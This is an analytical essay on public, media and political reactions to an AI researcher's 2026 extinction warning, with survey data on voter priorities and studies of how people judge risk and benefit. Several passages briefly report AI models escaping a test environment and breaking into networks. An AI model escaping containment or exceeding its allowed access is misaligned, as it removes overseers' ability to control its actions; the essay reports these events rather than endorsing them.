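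Part of the political response came before the resignation that drew attention to it. On 3 September, according to SmarterArticles, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI. Coxon posted his resignation on X on 8 September, and Hubinger replied in support within hours. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported the resignation by 07:33 UTC the next morning.

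Hubinger's job made a difference, because a departing employee might have a grievance but Hubinger still held a senior post at Anthropic. Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". The reply also gave the public a number, 10%. The article notes that researchers may use this figure to express deep uncertainty, but that almost nobody outside a lab would board a plane with those odds.

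Some people suspected that Coxon's warning was a publicity stunt, since Anthropic was about to sell shares. Coxon answered them on 9 September in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his shares would vest. A warning is more believable when the speaker gives something up to make it, although Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI.

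By then the post had more than 115 million views, and broadcasters soon covered the story. On 10 September the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus replied to a television interview with Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He found the warning useful as evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but complained that the media too rarely separated what Coxon knew from what he was guessing.

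Politicians reacted almost as fast. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. SmarterArticles reports that President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction and was worried about losing the AI race. The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of deliberately pacing AI progress, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed. Sanders and Casar formally unveiled their bill on 23 September (SmarterArticles).

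### Why this warning and not an earlier one?

Others had already said most of what Coxon said. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", posted when he left Anthropic in February 2026, got about a million. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. A view on X means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, but the almost twentyfold gap between Coxon and Leike is too large to dismiss.

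Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to anger about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, his warning did not coincide with a public backlash. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%, and 72% of the opponents cited electricity costs. People who already disliked the industry may have been more willing to believe the worst about it.

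This probably helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The July letter drew much less attention, even though it came months after opposition to data centres had become a majority view. It also had far more signatories, some of them more senior than Coxon, and followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment.

Chance may explain some of the rest. Lichtenberg also considers what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people who keep hearing a claim find it more plausible and repeat it, so others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is no evidence that the warning was right.

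An experiment on music shows how much such successes can depend on chance. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs on a website and download the ones they liked. They divided some participants into eight separate groups, whose members could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but one song came first in one group and 40th out of 48 in another. If warnings spread in a similar way, early shares from a few prominent accounts might have made Sharma's post the famous one, though there is no way to test this.

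### What changed, and for how long?

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The two-point fall after March is well within the margin of error. Americans had turned against AI during the previous year, before most of them had heard of Coxon. But the question is about daily life, so a person could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. Fear of extinction did rise in September on YouGov's separate question about it, though only among liberals.

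There is little sign that AI displaced other issues. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) includes monthly answers about the most important problem facing the country, and technology never got above 1% between January and July. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, found that only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among the three most important issues to voters in the midterm elections.

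After the episode, Pew surveyed 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). The economy was the top issue for voters in both parties (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). That same week, more people than ever chose inflation as their top issue in YouGov's polling (*Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue*, 2026). Just before the November vote, EconoTimes reported a survey in which living costs were well ahead of AI (*Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). These results rule out a dramatic rise for AI since July, but it could have gained several points without changing this order.

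In October, however, researchers at Chapman University found that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). These fears are about AI in general and could stem as much from jobs and fake videos as from Coxon.

Journalists kept returning to AI extinction risk for at least two weeks. The US radio programme On the Media devoted an episode to it, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), on 18 September. On 22 September, Linehan complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) that the coverage had left readers short of answers. Dates like these show that the story lasted longer than a weekend, but finding out when interest peaked and how quickly it fell would take weekly counts of news stories or internet searches.

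An earlier wave of talk about extinction followed the open letters and warnings of 2023. It died down as people began using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which appeared six months before Coxon resigned. Techdirt's *2024* attributes the decline to a backlash against exaggerated claims. The first explanation is boredom and the second is disbelief, and Downs's cycle accounts only for boredom.

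### Which explanations fit?

Downs's theory still fits events fairly well. The rise in attention in 2023 and the quiet that followed resemble his cycle, and he expected that a once-prominent problem could recapture public interest from time to time. But the theory doesn't predict when, so a revival in 2025 or 2030 would have fitted it just as well.

Slovic's scales suggest that AI was always capable of causing alarm. They cannot explain why the alarm came when it did, because extinction was just as dreadful in February, when Sharma resigned. Kasperson's account very closely describes how attention spread from Coxon's post through Hubinger, the broadcasters and the senators, but it would also have been consistent with the post attracting no attention.

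Kingdon's account of the politics is the most useful. Sanders and Casar had a proposal ready, the public was hostile to the industry and an election was two months away. A sudden alarm therefore gave their bill an audience it would not otherwise have had. The president's dismissal was the kind of political obstacle Kingdon would expect to block a proposal, however pressing the problem seemed.

Birkland's concept of a focusing event fits the resignation less well, because it harmed nobody and revealed only what some insiders believed. The summer's break-ins by AI models fit the concept much better but made less of an impression on the public, seemingly because a person willing to give up money was easier to understand than a security report. The break-ins may still have mattered indirectly. Coxon cited them as evidence of danger, and a warning about uncontrollable machines sounds less like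 science fiction after machines have escaped control in a small way.

### A danger with no survivors

Birkland compared what Congress did after different oil spills, and Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparation from the damage that later disasters did. There is no past case of human extinction to study, so people who want attention for AI extinction risk have to rely on substitutes such as insiders' testimony, smaller accidents and imagined scenarios.

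A hazard that has not yet caused a human disaster can sometimes win attention through a related event. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark scars as large as the Earth. No asteroid had ever destroyed a human city, but four years later NASA took on the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. The case was easy because everyone agreed that what had happened to Jupiter could happen to the Earth, and because looking for asteroids threatened nobody's profits. With AI, experts disagree about whether a model that breaks into a company's network is an early version of the system that might kill everyone or an ordinary security problem.

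Governments may fail to prepare for a hazard even when nobody disputes the warning. Leigh lists SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika as signs that a serious pandemic was possible, and notes that many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and tests when COVID-19 arrived. If countries failed to prepare despite recent outbreaks and specialists asking for money, a hazard supported only by argument is at a greater disadvantage.

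Sceptics can also point to a long record of false alarms. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that prominent people predicted the end of European civilisation after the First World War, and that the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought in 1979 that the world was heading unavoidably for nuclear war. These failures are a fair reason to distrust confident prophecy. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because people can look back over the record only if humanity has survived, so every past prediction of extinction will look to them like a false alarm. This problem matters less for most of Mueller's examples. A third world war would probably have left survivors who could say that the warnings had been right, so its absence does count against the people who called it certain.

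## Why do people who fear extinction rank other issues higher?

Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters both whether extinction from AI was likely and what their top two issues were, so its survey shows how much the two answers overlap. Extinction was likely according to 27% of voters, and 6% named AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters called extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

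That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and treated AI as a top issue, or roughly 7% of the 27% who expected extinction. The other 4 points of the 6% must come from the 73% of voters who did not call extinction likely, which is between 5% and 6% of that group. Voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a top issue.

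These rates are approximate because rounding could put each published percentage off by up to half a point, so the overlap could be anywhere from 1% to 3% of voters. At 3%, about 11% of believers would rank AI highly, two to three times the rate among other voters. At 1%, believers would be less likely than other voters to rank it highly. Across this range, about 89% or more of believers put at least two other issues first.

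If the two rates are this close, most people who make AI a priority have other reasons, such as jobs or electricity bills. That would be discouraging for campaigners who hope to make AI a higher priority by convincing more people of the danger. If every voter came to think extinction likely and ranked issues as current believers do, the share with AI in their top two issues would rise only from 6% to about 7%. People persuaded by a strong argument or a frightening event might rank issues differently, so this is not a forecast.

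The Argument's headline describes these voters as people who "don't care", which is too strong, since AI could still be third on their lists.

### How a low-ranked issue won 40 local votes

The November 2026 midterm elections produced a similar contrast. In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters across all 50 states (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026), about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Yet on the same day, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests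 about data centres (Mills, 2026).

Other polls gave AI much higher figures than Buchanan's.

| What people were asked in 2026 | Month | Share naming AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| The country's most important problem, in their own words (Gallup) | May | under 0.5% |
| Their two top issues (The Argument) | May–June | 6% |
| The most important issues for their vote (AP-NORC) | October | 35% |
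| Whether data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote (Gallup) | October | 30% |
| Whether data centres were a major factor in their vote (CBS News exit polls) | November | over half |
| What drove their vote (Cygnal) | November | 1% |

Much of the spread in these percentages comes from how many issues a person could name. In Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), which has the May result, only 2% of Americans named healthcare as the country's most important problem. In October's AP-NORC survey, where people could evidently name several issues, 69% included healthcare, EconoTimes reports. So a figure near zero on Gallup's open question is normal even for an issue that most voters consider important. AI's rank varies less than its percentage. Even in the AP-NORC survey, far fewer people named AI (35%) than the economy (85%) or the Iran war (64%).

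AI may be becoming more important to the public. In a spring survey described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine*, it ranked 29th out of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other.

In an election for Congress, a voter chooses between two candidates who each have positions on prices, healthcare, war and AI, so an issue that the voter ranks tenth will rarely change the choice. A local ballot measure covers a single issue, so an opinion on that issue is enough to decide a person's vote. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten Americans opposed building one locally, including 48% of all adults who were strongly opposed. That is easily enough to win a vote on data centres alone. The same opinion can matter little in a contest between candidates. Most Republicans did not want a data centre in their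 area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

Opponents of data centres can also win because nobody campaigns against them. When voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in June, the measure had no formal opposition, according to the magazine Governing. The firm behind a proposed facility had withdrawn in March and said it would stay out of the campaign. Places where many residents already object are probably the most likely to hold such votes, so winning 40 out of 41 may overstate opposition in the country as a whole.

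These results provide little evidence about fear of extinction. Monterey Park's residents complained of noise, air pollution and electricity rates, and Americans elsewhere worried about water. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks that broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from the complaints about bills.

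Politicians may respond to an issue even when few voters rank it first. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public resistance, though he had not seen their private polling.

### A loosely held answer

Many people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely may rank other issues higher because they do not firmly believe their answer. They may have formed the view when they heard the question, too recently for it to have affected their priorities.

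The survey at Harvard in March 2026, taken before and after a talk by Soares, suggests that people's estimates of this risk can be tentative. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35, and then took questions. Before the talk, 57% of the 89 people who completed both parts of the survey put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40% or more, but only 17% were very or completely confident in their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate afterward and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

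The audience was not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, while about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in 2024. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give higher numbers after hearing a speaker argue for them. They did not ask attendees to rank AI against other issues or check whether the new estimates lasted. Their results show that newcomers' estimates can move within about an hour, but not whether a higher estimate makes anyone treat AI as more important.

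If voters who fear extinction from AI aren't very sure of that view, it would explain why they ranked AI almost the same as other voters did in The Argument's poll. A pollster could test this by asking them how sure they are. If the confident ones also left AI out of their top two issues, something else would have to explain the ranking.

### A distant danger

Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which he and his colleagues consider already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans, and opinion shifted sharply once the decision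 was real.

People who fear extinction from AI may also think it is far off, in which case they can reasonably worry first about immediate problems such as rent. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, more than twice as many people thought extinction at least moderately likely within fifty years as within ten.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. A message picked as most compelling about as often as least compelling scored around zero.

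Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst, coming last or second to last in most demographic groups and only reaching fourth place among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The researchers wanted to find ways to get voters to press for AI regulation. They work for two organisations concerned with AI's effects and for a campaigning agency, and they take extinction risk seriously. Their earlier survey in five countries had suggested that jobs and relationships were promising themes. These aims don't invalidate the result, and because the researchers believe in the danger, they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail. But they did have a reason to present the result as a clear lesson for campaigners, and they go further than it allows when they call messages about existential risk "ineffective".

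This kind of test only ranks messages against one another. Nobody measured whether respondents signed anything, so the ranking doesn't show how many people each message would persuade. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. Clumsy wording could have lowered the extinction theme's average, just as one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme.

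Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for the poor showing but tested none of them. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and struggle to engage with dangers they cannot relate to their own experience. Avoidance of death fits the evidence least well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success although they also concerned mass death, and the public showed intense interest in news of suicides linked to chatbots. Both subjects are easier to picture than a takeover by machines, so unfamiliarity may be a bigger problem than fear.

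Coxon's resignation 11 months later also counts against the idea that people ignore talk of extinction. His warning reached an enormous audience, although reading a post takes much less commitment than contacting a representative.

People can worry about a danger that is physically distant. Cygnal's *What Is a Populist?* reports that in the months before the election, opposition to data centres grew most among suburban women, Midwesterners and adults aged 30 to 54, rather than among the voters living nearest to construction. Concern was strongest among people worried about costs and control. Higher electricity bills can seem like an immediate problem even to someone who has never seen a data centre.

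### Nothing to be done

People may also give a danger low priority because they see no way to affect it. The campaign adviser Mamo heard from voters who felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. Many respondents to Seismic's five-country survey described AI as something that happens to them. Even on jobs, the theme that did best in the message test, focus group members rarely thought of political action and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

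In November, voters worried about extinction had few ways to act on that worry. Few Americans thought either party handled AI better, so the worry gave voters little reason to prefer one candidate. Opponents of data centres in 41 places could vote on a specific proposal, and they did. This fits the idea that people act when they have a practical way to do so, but it doesn't prove it, because data centres also threaten residents with harms they can see.

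An experiment could test whether hopelessness leads people who expect extinction to rank AI below other issues. Researchers could tell a random half of them about a bill with a realistic chance of passing and of reducing the risk, then ask both halves to rank the issues. If hopelessness keeps AI low, the half who heard about the bill should rank it higher than the other half does.

### One voter's calculation

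Ignoring the danger may be reasonable for an individual. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that voters have little reason to study politics because one vote almost never decides an election. Economists call this rational ignorance.

Suppose a voter believes that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that electing a cautious candidate would lower it to 19%. Suppose also that the voter has a one in 10 million chance of casting the deciding vote, which is generous for most elections of national importance. Voting for the cautious candidate then reduces the voter's own chance of being killed by AI by

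1/100 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

One in a billion is about the risk of dying while driving a tenth of a mile in the United States, where roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. If the voter values their own life at $10 million, the benefit is worth one cent, too little to justify even a minute spent reading about AI policy.

But the same reasoning applies to every other issue. If the rival candidate would make the voter $2,000 better off, the voter still has only a one in 10 million chance of casting the deciding vote, so the expected gain is a fiftieth of a cent. On these numbers, a selfish voter has fifty times more reason to vote on extinction than on the economy. Although the small weight of a single vote can explain why people don't study politics, it cannot by itself explain why they rank inflation above extinction.

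The effort of becoming informed helps explain why people who fear extinction rank other issues higher. Voters learn about prices whenever they shop, but working out which candidate's AI policy would reduce the risk takes hours of unrewarded effort. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that a mistaken political belief does almost no harm to the individual voter who holds it, so people can believe whatever they find comfortable. By the same logic, a person can tell a pollster that humanity will probably die out without ever working out what follows from it.

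The calculation changes if the voter cares about other people. If one vote reduces the risk by one in a billion for each of about 8 billion people, it saves eight lives on average. The voter can then reasonably ignore the danger only if they give strangers very little weight or doubt that the candidate would reduce the risk. That doubt is easy to justify, because a company in another country might build the same system anyway, in which case the vote would save nobody, however large the risk is.

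Loosely held answers and the lack of a useful choice therefore explain the low ranking better than the small weight of one vote does. A single vote counts for far more in a town of 10,000 people than in a national election, so residents have somewhat more reason to think about a data centre than about a Senate race.

### How bad do people think extinction would be?

Even people who expect extinction may not see it as a special kind of disaster. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the death of everyone would also prevent all future generations.

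Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a similar comparison to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Most participants agreed that extinction was the worst outcome and should be prevented. But only about 23% of the British adults surveyed thought the difference between losing 80% of people and losing everyone was greater than the difference between losing no one and losing 80%.

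People seemed to be thinking mainly about the immediate deaths. When the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, about half judged extinction uniquely bad. About 77% did when the researchers described a future in which survivors would go on to build a much better world. The share was about 44% when the question was about zebras, which was also higher than for the original question about humans.

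The majority may not be mistaken, since philosophers disagree about whether it is a harm if future people are never born. The majority's answers suggest that they don't readily think of arguments about humanity's long future, and so compare extinction with wars and pandemics mostly by the number of deaths. This doesn't explain why anyone would rank extinction below inflation, because killing everyone alive is far worse than high prices even if future generations don't matter.

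### Could the low ranking be correct?

Some people think voters are right to rank AI extinction risk low because the risk is very small. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes the argument that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence, whose aims would then conflict lethally with ours. If any step in that argument is very unlikely, so is the conclusion. El Louadi wrote before the break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026. Those break-ins weaken the claim that loss of control is purely hypothetical, but they do not show that it would be lethal.

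At the 2025 rate of road deaths, an American has about a 0.5% chance of dying in a crash over 50 years. A 1% chance of extinction over the same period would be twice as dangerous to that person, and few people think governments should ignore road safety. A sceptic who wants AI extinction risk near the bottom of the list of government priorities therefore has to think it is well below 1%, or argue that no known policy would reduce it much. Both positions are defensible. Governments know roughly what money spent on hospitals achieves, but nobody knows how much a given AI law would reduce the risk of extinction.

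The sceptics' case may justify ranking other issues higher, but it can't explain why 25% of voters in The Argument's poll left AI out of their top two issues, because those voters had just said extinction was likely.

Some critics also worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from problems that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select only the convenient results. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or stressed its benefits, and then reported how concerned they were about various risks.

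Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

The experiments measured concern soon after a brief exposure to headlines, and people can report concern about any number of problems at once. But legislatures have to choose which bills to debate, and newspapers what to put on their front pages. Extinction risk could still crowd out other harms there, even if headlines about it do not make readers less concerned about those harms.

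## Does a useful technology seem less dangerous?

Few people want to ban cars, despite the number of road deaths. Drivers may know how dangerous cars are and consider them worth it, or cars may be so useful that they seem safer than they are. A warning about AI might change the mind of someone who underestimates the danger because they like their chatbot, but probably not of someone who has already weighed the danger and accepted it.

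### How much risk will people accept for a benefit?

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use accident statistics to work out how much risk people accept in return for a technology's benefits. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so the risks people ran would show how much risk they were willing to take. For several activities, he estimated the death rate and the yearly value of the benefit per person. He concluded that accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, and that people accept about 1,000 times more risk when they take it voluntarily.

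Suppose the public tolerates one death a year per million people from a technology that is worth $100 a year to each person and that nobody can opt out of. By the cube rule, doubling the benefit to $200 would multiply the tolerated deaths by 2³, to eight per million. If people could choose whether to use the $200 technology, they would accept about 1,000 times as many deaths, or 8,000 per million.

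Starr's exact rule did not hold when Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to his figures. They found that accepted risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones, so doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by about 3.5 or about 64. Because the powers differ, the ratio between accepted voluntary and involuntary risk also changes with the benefit. The involuntary curve had only three usable points (cars, commercial flights and electric power), and the position of the electricity point depended heavily on the method used. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but another reasonable method gave about $100.

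Starr had also found that miners' accident rates rose with roughly the cube of their wages. But miners would earn something even in a perfectly safe mine, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the work itself. Risk then rose in proportion to the remaining pay.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues raised the more basic objection that people may put up with a risk without finding it acceptable. A commuter with no bus route has to drive, however dangerous the road is. The researchers asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters to rate the benefits and current risks of 30 activities and technologies, and to say what level of risk would be acceptable. The members thought most current risks were too high, and their ratings of current risk bore little relation to their ratings of benefit. But the level of risk they called acceptable rose with benefit.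 This small group agreed with Starr that a larger benefit justifies a larger risk, but disagreed that society had already found the right balance.

The objection applies even more strongly to AI extinction risk, because giving up a chatbot leaves a person's risk of extinction almost unchanged, while a driver who sells the car escapes much of the danger of driving. Using a chatbot therefore doesn't show that a person accepts the extinction risk.

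### Judging by a feeling

Starr's approach treats risk and benefit as separate quantities that people weigh against each other, but psychologists have found that people's judgements of the two are often linked. In surveys, the riskier people think something is, the less beneficial they tend to rate it. They see smoking and food additives as risky and not very beneficial, and vaccines and X-rays as beneficial and not very risky. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, hypothesise that actual risk and benefit tend to rise together, because societies ban activities that are both dangerous and useless, but they do not measure this.

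Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic looked for the reason in 1994. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, explains that the 1994 study also had people rate their feelings about each activity on scales such as good to bad and nice to awful. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risk low and its benefit high, while people who disliked it did the opposite. This suggested that people base both judgements on their overall feeling about the activity, a shortcut called the affect heuristic.

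But careful thought could produce the same pattern. Someone might be asked how risky vaccines are, weigh the side effects against the diseases prevented, and answer "not very", meaning that vaccines are safe on balance. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feeling played a part.

In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and mobile phones, for Australian society. An on-screen clock limited 28 students to about five seconds per rating, while the other 26 had no time limit. The researchers expected the hurried students to rely more on feeling, because they had less time to weigh pros and cons, and to show a stronger negative link between their risk and benefit ratings.

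The correlation between the two ratings can run from −1, when one always falls as the other rises, through 0, when there is no straight-line relationship, to +1, when the two always rise together. Within each student's own ratings, the correlation averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. That difference had borderline statistical significance, even in a test that looked only for an effect in the expected direction.

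The researchers then compared students with each other on each item. The average correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks it was −0.71 with time pressure and +0.07 without, but for mobile phones the inverse relationship was slightly stronger among the unhurried students. Slovic and colleagues later wrote that time pressure "increased greatly" the inverse relationship, which is a fair description of the comparisons between students but overstates the effect on the ratings within each student.

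The second experiment tested the cause more directly. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon (the paper gives both 213 and 219) read short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Four groups read different versions, which described high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. No passage mentioned both risks and benefits, but students rated both on ten-point scales before and after reading.

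Information about high benefits lowered the average judged risk of all three technologies, while information about low benefits raised the judged risk only of natural gas. The paper gives exact averages for only one case, in which students read about risk instead of benefits. After reading that nuclear power was safe, they lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage had not discussed its advantages as a source of electricity.

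Many individual students did not respond this way. The passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction in only half of 657 attempts. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and stayed the same in 31%.

Some of the students who did respond may have been reasoning sensibly. A power station that rarely has accidents does more good for society, so learning that it is safe is a reason to rate its benefit higher. Finucane and colleagues accept that their experiments do not rule out deliberate thought.

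Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the second experiment in two larger studies, reported in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), and again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit. Telling people that a technology had low benefits again did not change how risky they thought it was. If people judge AI the same way, praising its usefulness could make it seem safer, but persuading them that it is useless would not make it seem more dangerous.

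### Comparing technologies and comparing people

Even if useful technologies seem safer than less useful ones, people who find a particular technology useful may not fear it less than other people do. In this invented example, three people rate three products from 0 to 10.

| | X-rays | Cars | Cigarettes | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | benefit 7, risk 1 | benefit 4, risk 4 | benefit 1, risk 7 | benefit 4, risk 4 |
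| Ben | benefit 8, risk 2 | benefit 5, risk 5 | benefit 2, risk 8 | benefit 5, risk 5 |
| Cal | benefit 9, risk 3 | benefit 6, risk 6 | benefit 3, risk 9 | benefit 6, risk 6 |
| Product's average | benefit 8, risk 2 | benefit 5, risk 5 | benefit 2, risk 8 | |

Products with higher average benefit ratings have lower average risk ratings. But the people who give higher benefit ratings also give higher risk ratings, because Cal gives higher numbers than Ana for everything. A researcher who had only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that Cal, who sees the most benefit in cars, fears them least.

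Neither correlation would prove that seeing a benefit reduces fear. Cigarettes are deadly and have little use, so people who judge them accurately would rate them high on risk and low on benefit. People who trust engineers may rate every technology as both safe and useful. Fear may also make the benefits look smaller, and some people may deny a danger because they dislike the proposed remedy.

### Ratings of AI

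For AI, perceived risk and benefit are negatively correlated, both across the things AI might do and across people. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each person rated the risk and benefit of a random 15. The correlation between risk and benefit was −0.52 across the 71 statements and −0.64 across people, so respondents who saw more benefit in AI generally saw less risk in it.

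Perceived benefit also mattered somewhat more than perceived risk to how positively people viewed a statement. Together, the two ratings explained about 96% of the variation in overall value between statements. The fit is so close that people may have been making the same good-or-bad judgment in all three ratings, as the affect heuristic would suggest.

But the wording of the statements could produce much of this pattern. "AI improves our health" describes something good and "AI is misused by criminals" something bad, so a person could rate them in opposite ways without relying on any general feeling about AI. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of statements may have biased the results. This objection applies less to the correlation across people, because each person rated a random selection of the statements.

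The ratings for extinction are odd. "AI destroys humanity" scored 42 for risk, the same as AI deciding who gets a large loan and well below AI administering justice (65). It scored −29 for benefit, higher than AI creating valuable works of art (−38), though few people can really think extinction is more useful than art. Participants may have answered carelessly, since the typical person finished the whole survey in about ten minutes, or they may have disagreed about what "risk" and "useful" meant. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that surveys of this kind record how risky people find an application but not what they think could go wrong.

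### Do heavy users worry less?

If usefulness makes AI seem safer, people who use it a lot should worry about it less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 253 Americans who had not used AI in the past month with 583 light users and 483 heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. The table shows the share of each group who, in June and July, expected AI's effect over the next ten years to be negative.

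| Expected negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much less pessimistic than non-users about AI's overall effect, but just as likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy. This suggests that a single feeling about AI did not determine every answer. Heavy users may have learned from experience that AI helps them study, but a good chatbot gives them no reason to think that their job or their data is safe.

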